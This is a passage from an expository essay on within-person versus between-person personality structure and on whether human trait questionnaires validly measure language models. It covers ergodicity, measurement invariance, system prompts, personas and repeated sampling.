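| 43 patients with anxiety or depression and 35 healthy people | Depressed mood and anhedonia | 0.47 (0.23) | 0.75 (0.07) |
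| Same people | Depressed mood and worry | 0.40 (0.22) | 0.71 (0.08) |
| Same people | Fear and avoidance | 0.23 (0.23) | 0.46 (0.11) |
| 69 people, with and without anxiety disorders | Heart rate and respiratory sinus arrhythmia | −0.35 (0.22) | −0.39 (0.08) |
| 83 patients with personality disorders | Positive and negative mood | 0.05 (0.23) | 0.01 (0.09) |
| People with depression, before a drug trial | Positive and negative mood | −0.33 (0.28) | −0.26 (0.07) |
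| People about to start mindfulness therapy | Positive and negative mood | −0.58 (0.21) | −0.50 (0.09) |
| Dutch volunteers | High-arousal positive and negative mood | −0.39 (0.22) | −0.43 (0.08) |
| Dutch volunteers | Low-arousal positive and negative mood | −0.46 (0.21) | −0.66 (0.07) |

Four of the five mood pairs had similar average correlations within individuals and across people. Fisher and colleagues counted the other five pairs in the table as disagreements. One is the pair of heart measurements, whose averages look alike in the table. When the researchers removed carry-over from one moment to the next, its average correlation within individuals weakened from −0.35 to −0.18.

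The choice of participants probably explains the gap for the three symptom pairs. Patients with anxiety or depression usually report both more worry and more depressed mood than healthy people, so putting the two groups in one sample raises the correlation across people. A sample of only patients might have shown a smaller gap.

The correlation varied widely from person to person for all nine pairs. For depressed mood and worry, it ranged from −0.11 in one person to 0.89 in another. A therapist who assumed the group figure of 0.71 for everyone would overestimate the correlation for most people.

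Fisher and colleagues instead emphasise that the correlations vary two to four times as widely among individuals as among groups. They calculate that, with a ratio of three, only 68% of individuals fall within the range that the group data would predict for 99.7%. That prediction misuses the spread among groups, because each group correlation comes from the same people on a different occasion. The spread therefore measures how steady the group's correlation is, not how much people differ from one another.

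Fisher and colleagues advise survey researchers to also measure some participants repeatedly. Speelman and colleagues found that most researchers assume ergodicity. Researchers make the same assumption in longitudinal studies, which follow people over time. Lundh describes a review by Richters of 39 such studies from eleven leading psychology journals. All 39 began with a question about individuals, switched to group statistics without comment, and ended with conclusions about individuals.

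### Stable people with different structures

People can vary a great deal from hour to hour and still have stable traits. In studies the psychologist William Fleeson published in 2001, students reported their Big Five states five times a day for two to three weeks. A state, such as how talkative someone has been in the past hour, has the same content as a trait but covers only a short time. Most students varied considerably, and Fleeson proposed treating a trait as the whole distribution of a person's states, with a centre and a spread. Ana's distribution for extraversion would have a higher centre than Emil's, although Emil at his liveliest may be more extraverted than Ana at her quietest.

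Later studies have measured how much of the variance in states comes from lasting differences between people. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites shares between 18% and 33% for the Big Five. In a six-day study of more than 900 people, *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality* found 16% for extraversion and 26% for both neuroticism and agreeableness. Item wording may explain some of the difference between traits, because ratings on "quiet – talkative" depend more on the moment than ratings on "distrustful – trusting".

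Even a share of 16% is enough for a stable average. If *s* is the share of variance between people, the reliability of a person's average, meaning the share of its variance that reflects lasting differences, is:

reliability of an average over *n* occasions = *n* × *s* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *s*)

One report has a reliability of 0.16. The average of 70 reports, collected five a day for two weeks, has a reliability of 0.93 if the reports are independent. Reports a few hours apart resemble each other, so the actual figure would be lower, but the average would still describe the person far better than any single report.

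A person's average score on a scale can be stable even if the items do not form a factor within that person. If Ana's averages for "lively" and "talkative" are the same every month, her extraversion score, the mean of the two, will be the same too, even if how lively she is on a given day is unrelated to how talkative she is. Fleeson's distributions are therefore good evidence that people differ in lasting ways on scales such as extraversion, but they do not show whether the behaviours that make up extraversion vary together in one person from day to day.

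Emorie Beck and Joshua Jackson studied that organisation in *Consistency and Change in Idiographic Personality* (2020), using a separate network for each person. Each point in a network is an item, and a line between two points shows how strongly the items go together in that person's reports after accounting for the other items. Ana's network is consistent if it resembles her own network at a later date, even if it differs from Emil's and does not contain five clusters of items. In this sense, structure can be a lasting characteristic of one person, just as an average level can.

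### Estimating shared and individual structure together

Fitting one model to everybody hides individual differences, and fitting a separate model to each person discards what people have in common, so several recent methods try to measure both.

Golino and colleagues' ergodicity information index is a single number that measures how much information an analyst loses by using one network for a group instead of a separate network for each person. The analyst estimates all of these networks from repeated measurements of many people. Because the index applies to the sample as a whole, it does not identify the items or people responsible for the loss.

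Chen, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Idiographic Personality Gaussian Process for Psychological Assessment*, built a model that gives each person an individual departure from a common structure. In simplified form, it divides the relations among a person's items into three parts:

item covariances of person *i* = part due to the shared loadings + part due to the extra loadings of person *i* + noise of each item

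The shared part has five factors, and the individual part adds one more factor for each person. A Gaussian process, a statistical model for quantities that change smoothly, describes how the levels change over time. Levels at nearby moments are similar, and how quickly the similarity fades can differ from person to person.

Chen and colleagues first estimated the shared loadings from 5,347 people who had each answered a 60-item Big Five questionnaire once. They then kept these loadings fixed while fitting the model to 93 students, who had answered questionnaires up to six times a day for three weeks. To limit fatigue, each of these questionnaires contained only 30 items from a pool of 45. The students completed 8,770 questionnaires, an average of 94 each.

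The model with individual loadings predicted 41.7% of the answers exactly, compared with 40.3% for the same model without them. Chen and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one model than under another. It favoured the individual loadings by *e* to the power of about 10,600. The factor is so large because it combines very small advantages over some 263,000 answers. On average, the individual loadings raised the probability of the answer a student gave by about 4%.

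They also gave the model 45 more numbers to adjust for each student, so it would be expected to fit the same answers better. Predicting answers the model has not seen is a fairer test. The individual version forecast later answers more accurately. It was also better at predicting the answers for one trait from those for the other four, except for extraversion, where it was slightly less accurate. So the students do seem to depart from the common structure, but that structure already accounts for most of what the model can predict.

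Chen and colleagues then sorted the students into four groups by how they departed from the population pattern. In one group, extraversion and agreeableness went together more closely than in the population, as they would in someone who is warm mainly when sociable. In another, agreeableness was less closely related to openness. The other two groups showed stronger forms of these two patterns. The sorting method always returns as many groups as the analyst requests, so the result does not show that there are four types of people. The patterns also concern how the traits relate to each other, so the items could still measure the same five traits in everyone.

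Xi's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Dynamic Individualized Latent Trait (DILT) Model*, splits the answers in a similar way. The model uses repeated answers on an ordered scale to estimate a trait structure common to everyone, each person's own pattern of which items vary together over time, and how long states persist and how they respond to situations. It estimates these in two phases to keep the results comparable between people. Xi applied it to 93 people and 45 items and found a common trait structure, but also substantial differences in how people's states are organised in daily life. Xi also worked on the earlier model, which was applied to the same numbers of people and items. The data are probably the same too, in which case the dissertation is not independent confirmation.

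### Real differences and sampling error

Short series of noisy answers make people look more different than they are. Researchers have presented differences between person-specific networks as evidence of radical heterogeneity. *Heterogeneity in Individual Network Analysis* (2023) examines whether current tools for comparing these networks can tell true differences from those that sampling error creates.

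By a rough calculation, sampling error accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in Fisher and colleagues' individual correlations between depressed mood and anhedonia. These correlations average 0.47, and each comes from about 130 reports. If the reports were independent, the standard error would be (1 − 0.47²) / √130, or about 0.07, while the observed standard deviation is 0.23. The ratio of the squares of these two numbers gives sampling error's share of the variance. That share is still only about 11% after the researchers remove the carry-over between reports.

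The shorter series came from people waiting for mindfulness therapy, who each completed between 30 and 60 reports. By the same calculation, again without the carry-over, sampling error accounts for between a fifth and almost half of the variance in their correlations. Much of the apparent variety in a study this short can therefore be noise, though probably not all of it.

Longer series would not remove every misleading difference. A healthy person who rates both depressed mood and anhedonia near zero in almost every report may show a weak correlation between the two only because, like Ana in the earlier example, they vary little. This may explain some of the spread in the sample of patients and healthy people.

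Allowing for individual differences can also make estimates less accurate, even when people do differ, as a simulation by Chen and colleagues illustrates. They created 10 artificial people with partly different loadings, gave each of them 20 items on 30 occasions, and repeated this 25 times. They then compared each estimated structure with the true one on a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no resemblance. A model that assumed one structure for everybody scored 0.26, while a model that estimated the shared and individual loadings at the same time scored 0.47. The best result, 0.13, came from estimating the shared loadings first and then keeping them fixed.

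The model that scored 0.47 still predicted unseen answers better than the model with one structure, getting 88% right compared with 79%. A model can therefore predict better without describing each person's structure more accurately. Nobody knows the true loadings for real students, so when individual models predict their answers well, this is better evidence that people differ than of how they differ.

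Hoekstra, Epskamp and Nierenberg (2024), in *Testing similarity in longitudinal networks*, proposed a direct test of whether two people's networks are equal. Researchers had previously compared networks by eye, correlated them, or relied on models of the whole group. In one application to symptoms of mental disorders, the test detected differences between the two networks in about a quarter of 14,878 pairs of people. The remaining pairs may also have different networks, because the test can miss real differences when the time series are short.

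More reports per person would help, but people get tired of answering and may change during a longer study. Sampling error is a smaller obstacle with a language model, since a researcher can collect thousands of answers from the same fixed weights.

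## What a trait score claims about one person or one model

A trait score can mean three different things, even when it is calculated from thousands of answers. "Ana is high in extraversion" can summarise her behaviour, such as talking a lot and being lively at parties. It can mean that she is more extraverted than most people in a group. Or it can mean that something inside Ana causes her to talk and go to parties. The same sentence about a language model has the same three possible meanings, and each needs different evidence.

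### Summary, position and cause

Ana's average of 4.5 on the two extraversion items is a summary of her answers. It describes her behaviour only if those answers match what she does and the items fairly sample what people mean by extraversion. The items don't have to correlate. Socioeconomic status is also a summary, which researchers build from measurements such as income and education. A pay rise increases a person's status score without being caused by it. Borsboom and colleagues point out that such an index can help predict someone's health even if it refers to nothing beyond the measurements that make it up.

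A person's position on a trait depends on other people. An IQ of 115, for example, means only that someone scored one standard deviation above the population's mean. *What is causal about individual differences* (Borsboom, 2015) argues that a person's level on a latent variable is relative in the same way. If the variable is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, "John's level is 1" means that 84% of the population is below him. John's 40 correct answers on a test would remain 40 however others performed, but his level on the latent variable has no such count behind it. Interpreting his level this way therefore requires a defined reference population, a good sample of it, and measurement invariance, meaning that the items relate to the trait in John as they do in the others.

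A psychologist who says that extraversion causes Ana's behaviour has to assume that she has some internal property that, if changed, would change how much she talks, how often she goes out and how lively she is. Neither her average nor her rank is evidence of such a property. Emil, the quietest of the five respondents in the earlier example, would be the most extraverted member of a group of even quieter people, even though nothing about him had changed.

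### The argument against a cause inside the person

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden's 2003 argument starts from the measurement equation, which gives each person one fixed trait level. A cause must vary with its effect, at least hypothetically. For example, striking a match can cause a house to burn down because the house would not have burned without it. But Einstein's intelligence has a single value in the model, so it can't vary with his answers to an intelligence test.

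Borsboom and colleagues argue that the claim "Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent" is really a comparison between people. The data behind the model show that less intelligent people score lower than Einstein, but not what would happen to his score if his own intelligence changed. Likewise, the claim that he would have failed the test with the intelligence of a fruit fly is really a comparison between humans and fruit flies.

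A change in one person's height lies on the same dimension as the differences in height between people, and anyone can check this. If Einstein puts on platform shoes, he can reach a shelf that only taller people could reach before. For intelligence or extraversion, somebody would first have to show that the two dimensions are the same.

Borsboom and colleagues also describe how Einstein might continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two and writes 13. Intelligence is not one of these steps, and it can't be shorthand for them either, because people with the same score may work through the items differently. One may fail an item because he forgets the patterns, another because he can't rotate shapes in his mind. The problem is worse for personality tests, where psychologists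 usually have no idea what happens between a person reading an item and answering it.

The example is less conclusive than it looks, because a quantity such as working memory capacity could influence every step without being a step itself. But a survey of many people would not show whether such a quantity exists in each of them, and the 2003 argument depends only on that point. Extraversion could still be a cause inside people, but according to the argument, a model of differences between people is not evidence that it is.

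Weinberger objected in 2015 that a cause in a population must be a cause in at least one of its members. Borsboom replied that a researcher could lower John's level from 1 to 0 either by changing John or by leaving him alone and raising the population mean by one standard deviation. Similarly, Vincenzo Nibali would not have worn the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France if he had finished second, but he could have finished second just because someone else cycled faster. A position can thus have effects without anything happening inside the person who holds it.

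This reply shows that one can claim without contradiction that traits cause only the differences between people, though few psychologists would want to stop there. Borsboom doubts that this view is plausible or sensible, and says that searching for the neural basis of personality makes hardly any sense if traits are only positions. Psychologists who want to explain what Ana does by her extraversion therefore need the stronger claim that Weinberger had in mind, which requires evidence about what happens within individuals.

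### Same structure, different structures or none

The conclusions we can draw from evidence about individuals depend on how the group's structure relates to the structure within each person. Borsboom and colleagues distinguish three cases. In one, a trait or state is *locally homogeneous*, meaning that the same latent variable model describes both the differences between people and the variation within each person. They suggest arousal and anxiety as candidates. If they are right about anxiety, Ana on an anxious day resembles a more anxious person in every respect that matters to the test, and psychologists can defend a causal account both between people and within each person.

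A *locally heterogeneous* trait has a clear structure across people, but its structure within a person varies from one person to another. Distress, for example, might be a single dimension for some people and several for others. Molenaar's simulations showed that a survey can easily miss these differences, even when people have different numbers of factors.

The remaining case is a trait that hardly changes within anyone, so no factor appears in a person's repeated answers. Borsboom and colleagues call such a trait *locally irrelevant*. It can still distinguish people from one another, but they conclude that it should not be used to explain what an individual does. If the Big Five really are stable traits, Borsboom and colleagues would expect them to be locally irrelevant, though they note that Borkenau and Ostendorf's diary data seem to contradict this.

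A constant trait can explain behaviour, so their conclusion about stable traits goes too far if it means otherwise. For example, poor eyesight that never changes explains why someone misreads road signs every day. Repeated tests of that person's uncorrected vision would vary mostly because of measurement error, but giving them glasses would reveal the cause. A researcher therefore has to intervene to find out what a constant trait does.

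It is easier to measure how consistently a language model answers an item than how consistently a person does. Suppose 70% of people with John's level of intelligence get an item right. Perhaps each of them has a 0.7 probability of answering correctly, or perhaps 70% always get it right and 30% never do. The survey data would be the same in both cases. To find out which is true of John, a psychologist would have to ask him the same question many times and erase his memory after each answer. With a language model, a researcher only has to send the item in a thousand separate requests.

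Asking a model the same item repeatedly shows how it answers that item, but not whether its answers to different items share a source. If the weights and the prompt stay the same and each item is sent in a separate request, the answers are independent draws, and the expected correlations between items are zero. Extraversion would then look locally irrelevant whatever was going on inside the model. Answers to different items can rise and fall together only if something else varies, such as the wording of the prompt, the persona or the earlier part of a conversation.

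### Lamiell, McCrae and Costa, and formal theories

Borsboom and colleagues list a 1987 book by the psychologist James Lamiell among works that had argued, on independent grounds, against using such traits to explain an individual's behaviour. A later article by Lamiell discusses the word "nomothetic", which the philosopher Wilhelm Windelband coined in 1894 for sciences that look for general laws. *Beyond nomothetics and idiographics* (Phan, Modersitzki and colleagues, 2025) uses Lamiell's article to explain how the word's meaning shifted. Gordon Allport, who brought the term into American personality psychology, mostly took knowledge of "people in general" to mean knowledge of people in the aggregate. A general law in Windelband's sense would have to hold for every person, whereas a correlation across people need not hold for any of them.

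Like Molenaar's argument, this counts against inferring a law about each member from a pattern in the population, but statements about where a member ranks in that population can still be true. If Ana is more extraverted than 90% of adults, that is a fact about her, though also about the other adults.

Robert McCrae and Paul Costa defend the opposite view, that traits are causes. They treat the Big Five as biologically based tendencies, and Borsboom cites them for the claim that extraversion causes people to go to parties. Their view adds to the statistics the premise that everyone has the same tendencies in different amounts and that these tendencies act on behaviour. If so, a person's position on the test indicates something inside that person.

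The hypothesis that a trait has a biological basis in each person is coherent, but much of the evidence that might seem to support it is about differences between people. A heritability of 0.5 for extraversion means that genetic differences account for half the variance in a population. Borsboom and colleagues compare the mistake of concluding that genes produced half of any one person's extraversion to the mistake of assuming that a trait found by comparing people exists within each of them. Genes could also make different people sociable in different ways, and the trait would still be heritable. Someone defending the same view of a language model could not appeal to biology and would have to identify a mechanism in its weights.

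In *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, Denny Borsboom and Jonas Haslbeck suggest a way to make claims about mechanisms testable. They distinguish data, phenomena and theories. A data point records one answer by one person on one occasion. A phenomenon is a robust pattern across many data points, such as the positive correlations among different tests of ability. Theories explain phenomena. Newton's laws, for example, explain the general shape of a falling body's path, not the fall of one apple. They want psychological theories to be stated mathematically because verbal theories are too vague for researchers to reliably derive such patterns from them, whether the patterns are across people or within one person.

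A toy theory of extraversion shows how this would work. Suppose that every conversation improves a person's mood by a fixed amount, the reward, and that a better mood makes the next conversation more likely. The reward is large for Ana and close to zero for Emil. A simulation should then show that people with larger rewards talk more and are in a better mood on average, and that Ana's mood and talkativeness rise and fall together from day to day, while Emil's hardly do. A survey could contradict the first prediction, and a diary study could contradict the second. In this theory, Ana's reward is a cause even though it never changes, because it determines how her mood and her talking affect each other.

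### Why one person can take a test validated on many

Psychologists test single people all the time, so we can't object to testing a language model just because there is only one of it. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, point out that nobody can validate a test on a single individual. Psychologists can still test Ana because researchers have already validated the test on other people from the population she belongs to.

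The Big Five Inventory-2, a common 60-item questionnaire, is intended for English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, according to *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026). Researchers gave the items to a sample of such adults, estimated the loadings and checked how well the statistical model fitted. A psychologist who gives Ana the test assumes that the same loadings apply to her. Her own data do not prove this, but the assumption is reasonable because she belongs to the population the sample represents and nothing known about her suggests an exception.

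If a person belongs to the population that was compared, her score can also be used to predict her behavior. Suppose that extraversion scores correlate at 0.3 with the number of parties people attend. If Ana scores one standard deviation above the mean, the best linear prediction is that her party attendance is 0.3 standard deviations above the mean. The prediction may be wrong for Ana, but it will be right on average for people with her score, which is all a company needs when it tests job applicants.

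None of this requires a cause inside Ana. If she belongs to the population, the psychologist can interpret her score as a position in it and use it for these predictions. The score doesn't show whether her extraversion items vary together over time or have a common cause. It also may not give her position correctly if she belongs to a subgroup for which the items work differently, like the patients with Parkinson's disease in the earlier example. Psychologists therefore check for measurement invariance between groups such as men and women or native and non-native speakers.

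### What a language model lacks, and what could replace it

The reason for applying the human loadings to Ana, that she is an English-speaking adult aged 18 to 89, does not hold for a language model. Sühr and colleagues call this *population mismatch* and compare giving a model a personality test to putting a heart monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

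Ye and colleagues add a further problem, *construct mismatch*. Psychologists developed the Big Five to describe people, who have bodies and social lives, and the dimensions that matter in a model's behaviour may differ. They compare this to a known mistake in cross-cultural psychology, in which researchers use a test from one culture in another without checking whether the concept means the same there.

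Despite both problems, a trait score still summarizes a model's answers, such as an average of 4.2 across ten extraversion items. But the score describes the model's conduct only if those answers match what it does elsewhere, and often they don't. Ye and colleagues report that the values models express in forced-choice tests frequently differ from those they show in conversations with people, and that studies have found similar gaps for personality.

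The human position could be restored by showing measurement invariance between people and models. In the definition that Sühr and colleagues use, this means:

probability of each pattern of answers, given the trait level and the group = probability of that pattern, given the trait level alone

For a score to measure the same trait in people and models, a person and a model with the same trait level must be equally likely to give each answer. Similar averages are not evidence of this. In one human reference sample, the averages for the five traits lay between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Because about half the items are reverse-keyed, a model that always chooses the same option can score close to that range. Sühr and colleagues object that comparing averages barely tests whether people and models share a trait. Researchers can say that the model resembles humans if the averages match,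 and that it has a different personality if they don't.

The researchers compared item loadings for people and GPT-4. They gave GPT-4 the Big Five Inventory-2 100 times at a temperature of 1, keeping its earlier answers in the prompt. They had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied. In a sample of 470 people, the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading of 0.60 on openness, so openness accounted for 36% of the variance in the answers. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variance. The researchers conclude that this item cannot be used to measure a language model's personality.

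However, the human loading comes from differences between 470 people, while the GPT-4 loading comes from variation between runs of one model. The loading may have shrunk, as Ana's did in the earlier example, only because openness varies less between runs than between people. All else equal, reducing the variance in openness to about 12% of the human value would lower the loading from 0.60 to 0.25. This can't be the whole explanation, because the item's loading on conscientiousness also changed, from 0.04 to −0.21, although with only 100 runs, part of that change could be due to chance. The example shows that the human loadings don't describe repeated runs of GPT-4, but not whether they would describe differences between models.

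That would take a reference population of models, which could also replace the missing premise. A score could then mean that a model is more extraverted than 80% of other models, without any comparison to people. But nobody has settled which models belong to the population. Ye and colleagues note that researchers report raw scores without context, apply human norms or compare whichever models they happen to have tested. Sühr and colleagues cite a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of them derived from a very small number of pre-trained models. Counting each as a separate individual would give a few groups of related models too much weight in the population.

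Positions among models would also go out of date quickly. In Borsboom's example, John falls from 1 to 0 without changing if everybody else moves up. A model with fixed weights could fall from the 80th percentile for talkativeness to the 40th within a year if companies released more talkative models, though its users would notice no difference.

Researchers could instead look for structure within the single model by varying its circumstances or changing its internal activity, and observing which behaviours change together. This would provide the most direct evidence for a causal reading and needs no reference population. It might reveal dimensions quite unlike the Big Five. Some studies that Ye and colleagues review have already built separate systems of values for language models, but these systems differ between studies and may depend on the tests and models used.

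Different kinds of evidence support different claims about a model. If a test measured the same trait in the same way in people and models, that would justify placing a model on the human scale. Data from a population of models would justify comparing one model with the others, provided that the test items also work the same way in all of them. Evidence of structure within a single model could justify saying that several of its behaviours have a common source, even if no other model shares that source.

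Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop using human tests on AI. Their argument against reading the scores as human traits is sound, but it does not rule out every use of the questions. A company could put the same 50 statements to each new version of its chatbot to see whether an update has changed the answers. The questionnaire would then be a fixed set of prompts, and the company would not have to assume that it measures a trait. Sühr and colleagues accept a similar use of benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do. They think a benchmark can usefully rank models even if it does not measure anything like intelligence.

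### What counts as the individual

A person taking a test is one body with one memory, but for a language model, at least four things could count as the individual. The meaning of "this model is extraverted" depends on which one the sentence refers to.

The weights are the easiest to identify, since a researcher can copy them exactly. But getting answers from them also requires a prompt and settings such as the temperature, so a score for "the weights" is always a score under particular conditions.

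Users usually interact with a product, which combines a model's weights with a system prompt, the instructions that the company running the service places before the user's text. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) gave five models system prompts describing high, medium or low levels of each Big Five trait. When the prompt described someone extremely messy, lazy and careless, scores fell on tests of truthfulness and ethical judgement, among others. Scores for general knowledge also fell in some models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but hardly changed in others. The system prompt therefore affects much more of a product's behaviour than its answers to a questionnaire.

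The individual could also be a persona, such as a cheerful tutor. A persona doesn't have to correspond to one product, because one product can play many characters and different models can play the same one. A high extraversion score may describe the tutor correctly but reveal little about the model's weights, just as playing an extravert well doesn't show that an actor is extraverted.

The smallest thing a trait score could describe is a single conversation. Earlier answers become part of the prompt and can influence later ones, which makes a conversation the closest candidate to a person with a memory. But it ends when the user leaves, so it can hardly have a lasting tendency. The model's behavior may not even be stable during the conversation. Fitz and colleagues cite research in which models followed their instructions less closely as a dialogue went on.

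Whether to score a model with one system prompt or across many depends on what the score is for, and a score made for one purpose can't simply be used for the other. A hospital buying a chatbot needs to know about the product its patients will use, including the system prompt. A developer choosing between two models to build on wants to know what the weights contribute under many different prompts.

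### One model under two system prompts

Researchers also disagree about whether a language model resembles an individual or a population. Peereboom and colleagues call this the measurement unit problem. Because a model has learned from the writing of countless people, it could be like a population, with each answer coming from one member, or like one "average" person. Peereboom and colleagues assume a population in their experiment, which compares the structure of repeated answers from GPT models with that of human answers, but they acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong. Sühr and colleagues list the question as an open problem. They also treat GPT-4 as a population in their example, partly because treating models as individuals would require defining a representative sample of models. Ye and colleagues describe both views and a hybrid, in which researchers vary the wording of the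 prompts without asking the model to play different characters.

A hypothetical example shows what each view implies. A company uses the same weights for two products, a travel assistant and a legal search tool. The travel assistant's system prompt tells it to be warm and chatty, and the legal tool's prompt tells it to answer in as few words as possible. On ten extraversion items, after reverse-scoring where needed, the travel assistant averages 4.4 and the legal tool 1.8. Within each product, every item has a variance of 0.25 across repeated runs, and the items are uncorrelated.

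On the individual view, the model is one subject in two situations, like Ana at a party and at a funeral. Its average score is 3.1 if both products count equally, but 4.1 if nine out of ten conversations are about travel. Neither average describes a product that anyone uses. Ye and colleagues note that researchers who take this view usually test a model in its default settings, to measure tendencies it acquired in training. But the default settings are a third configuration, which neither group of customers will use. There is also no obviously neutral prompt. Fitz and colleagues point out that telling a model to be neither high nor low on a trait changes its usual behaviour, because training has given it a profile that isn't neutral.

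The individual view can still be right about the weights if something carries over from one prompt to the other. For example, the company might try a second model that averages 4.0 as the travel assistant and 1.4 as the legal tool. The first model scores 0.4 higher in both roles, just as a lively person may be livelier than others at both parties and funerals. If this held across many prompts, we could reasonably attribute a lasting difference to the weights. If the models' order reversed from one prompt to the next, neither would have a single position. Ye and colleagues cite research on the internal workings of models which found that values learned in training and values requested in a prompt depend on partly different components, which makes a carry-over plausible.

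On the population view, the runs of both products form one group. With 100 runs of each, the difference between the products adds 1.3² = 1.69 to every item's variance and to the covariance of every pair of items. Two items then correlate at 1.69 / (1.69 + 0.25), or 0.87, and Cronbach's alpha for the ten items is about 0.99. If the researcher includes only the travel assistant, the expected alpha is zero. The items and weights are the same in both analyses, so the high alpha comes from the researcher's decision to include two system prompts that differ in chattiness.

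The population view therefore suits a researcher who wants to know how widely a model's behaviour can range and how consistently it follows a description. Ye and colleagues note that some researchers regard a wide range as a sign of unstable values and others as a useful ability to represent different people. A factor found this way describes a set of prompts as played by one model, and a researcher who selects other prompts may find a different factor. It cannot show that the travel assistant has a trait, just as a survey of many people cannot show that extraversion is a factor within Ana.

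Peereboom and colleagues blur this distinction when they consider what would follow if a model were an individual. They agree that nobody could then estimate its trait structure adequately from their data, but they still expect its scores for honesty to correlate negatively with its scores for callous and manipulative traits, because they do in people. That human correlation comes from differences between people, and one individual's scores need not follow it from run to run. The travel assistant's scores might be unrelated or even rise together without contradicting anything known about humans.

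They also propose comparing the variance between responses with the variance within them. In the two products, the system prompts account for 1.69 of the 1.94 points of variance in each item, or 87%, and random sampling accounts for the rest. A researcher who mixed responses from both products without recording each response's prompt could mistake the company's instruction for a trait of the model.

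## Variation across repeated samples and prompts

A language model can answer the same questionnaire thousands of times, so a researcher might treat its outputs like the repeated measurements of one person in P-technique. The comparison partly holds because a fixed model's outputs are stationary almost by construction.

### Why the averages converge

Suppose the weights, the temperature and the list of possible prompts stay fixed, and so does the probability of using each prompt. The argument then goes as follows:

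1. For each request, the researcher draws a prompt at random from the list, and the model's answer is a random draw from the probabilities that its weights assign to that prompt.
2. Nothing carries over between requests, so all answers are independent draws from one distribution. The mean, variance and correlations are the same at request 10 as at request 10,000, which makes the process stationary.
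3. By the law of large numbers, the average answer approaches a fixed expected value.

If the answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of their average is 0.05 after 100 requests and 0.005 after 10,000.

Models that run on a company's servers may not fully meet the assumption. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, sent one physics problem to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for about three months. The average score showed no drift, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages. They suggest that the provider may save computing power at busy times. Single answers vary far more than averages of ten, so by a rough calculation the rhythms account for only about 2% of their variance. But a researcher who collects thousands of answers in one afternoon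 would get an estimate that is precise only for that afternoon. Running an open model on one's own computer avoids the problem.

### Who chooses the prompts

The value that the average approaches depends on the model and on the researcher:

long-run average = sum over all prompts of (probability of the prompt × expected answer to that prompt)

The expected answers belong to the model, but the researcher sets the probabilities. The same is true of correlations. The earlier split of a cross-sectional covariance also works with prompts in place of people:

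covariance of two items = covariance of their expected answers across prompts + average covariance within a prompt

If each item goes out in a separate request, the last term is zero. As with the travel assistant and the legal search tool, any remaining correlation depends on which prompts the researcher includes. In this invented example, one model rates itself on two extraversion items after the prompt has described a situation:

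| Situation in the prompt | Expected answer on "talkative" | Expected answer on "lively" |
|---|---|---|
| Party | 5 | 5 |
| Job interview | 4 | 2 |
| Dance class | 2 | 4 |
| Funeral | 1 | 1 |

If the researcher uses all four situations equally often, the expected answers correlate at +0.6. They correlate at +1 if the researcher uses only the party and the funeral, and at −1 if the researcher uses only the interview and the dance class. More samples would make each estimate more precise but would not bring the three correlations closer together.

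A diary study has less of this problem. If Ana gets phone prompts at random times to report on the past hour, the situations come from her own life, and she has chosen many of them herself. A language model has no daily life to sample, so the nearest equivalent is a random sample of its conversations with users. That sample describes a product in use, and it changes when the users change.

Stationarity also does not imply homogeneity, the condition that the same process describes every individual. Ten million answers from one model cannot show how another model's answers vary, and there is direct evidence that models differ in this. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 11 models under about 54 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt. Within each model, they correlated answers about intended behaviour with choices in a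 later task. The correlation, averaged over several tasks and measures, was +0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Giving a model the same questionnaire repeatedly does not increase the number of respondents. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gave 300 items to 25 models 30 times each and weighted the runs so that each model counted as one respondent. The repetitions made each model's scores more precise, but the sample size for comparing models was still 25.

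### Four sources of variation

A model's answers can vary for at least four reasons, which researchers often mix in one experiment.

| What changes | What the variation can reveal |
|---|---|
| Random sampling of tokens | How strongly the model favours one answer to an item |
| Wording and order of the items | How much a score depends on the form of the test |
| Earlier turns of the conversation | How much earlier answers influence later ones |
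| The situation that the prompt describes | How the answers respond to circumstances |

Only the situation described in the prompt resembles the occasions across which human states vary. Fleeson's students answered the same questions as they went from a lecture to lunch to a party.

*Personas Are Not People* (2026) describes behaviour as the sum of a stable level, a response to the situation and noise. With a model, a researcher can measure the noise on its own by repeating the same situation in separate requests.

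### Repeating the questionnaire

Peereboom and colleagues varied almost nothing except the random sampling. For each run, they drew a temperature between 0 and 1 at random. They gave two questionnaires about 400 times to each of three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have since replaced. They also tested 365 people in the UK. One questionnaire, the HEXACO-60, measures honesty-humility and five traits broadly similar to the Big Five. The other has 42 items on dark traits such as sadistic cruelty.

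GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, which made factor analysis impossible. For example, it chose "not at all like me" for every item on sadistic cruelty in all 401 runs. For the other two models, the dark-trait items shared too little variance to justify a factor analysis.

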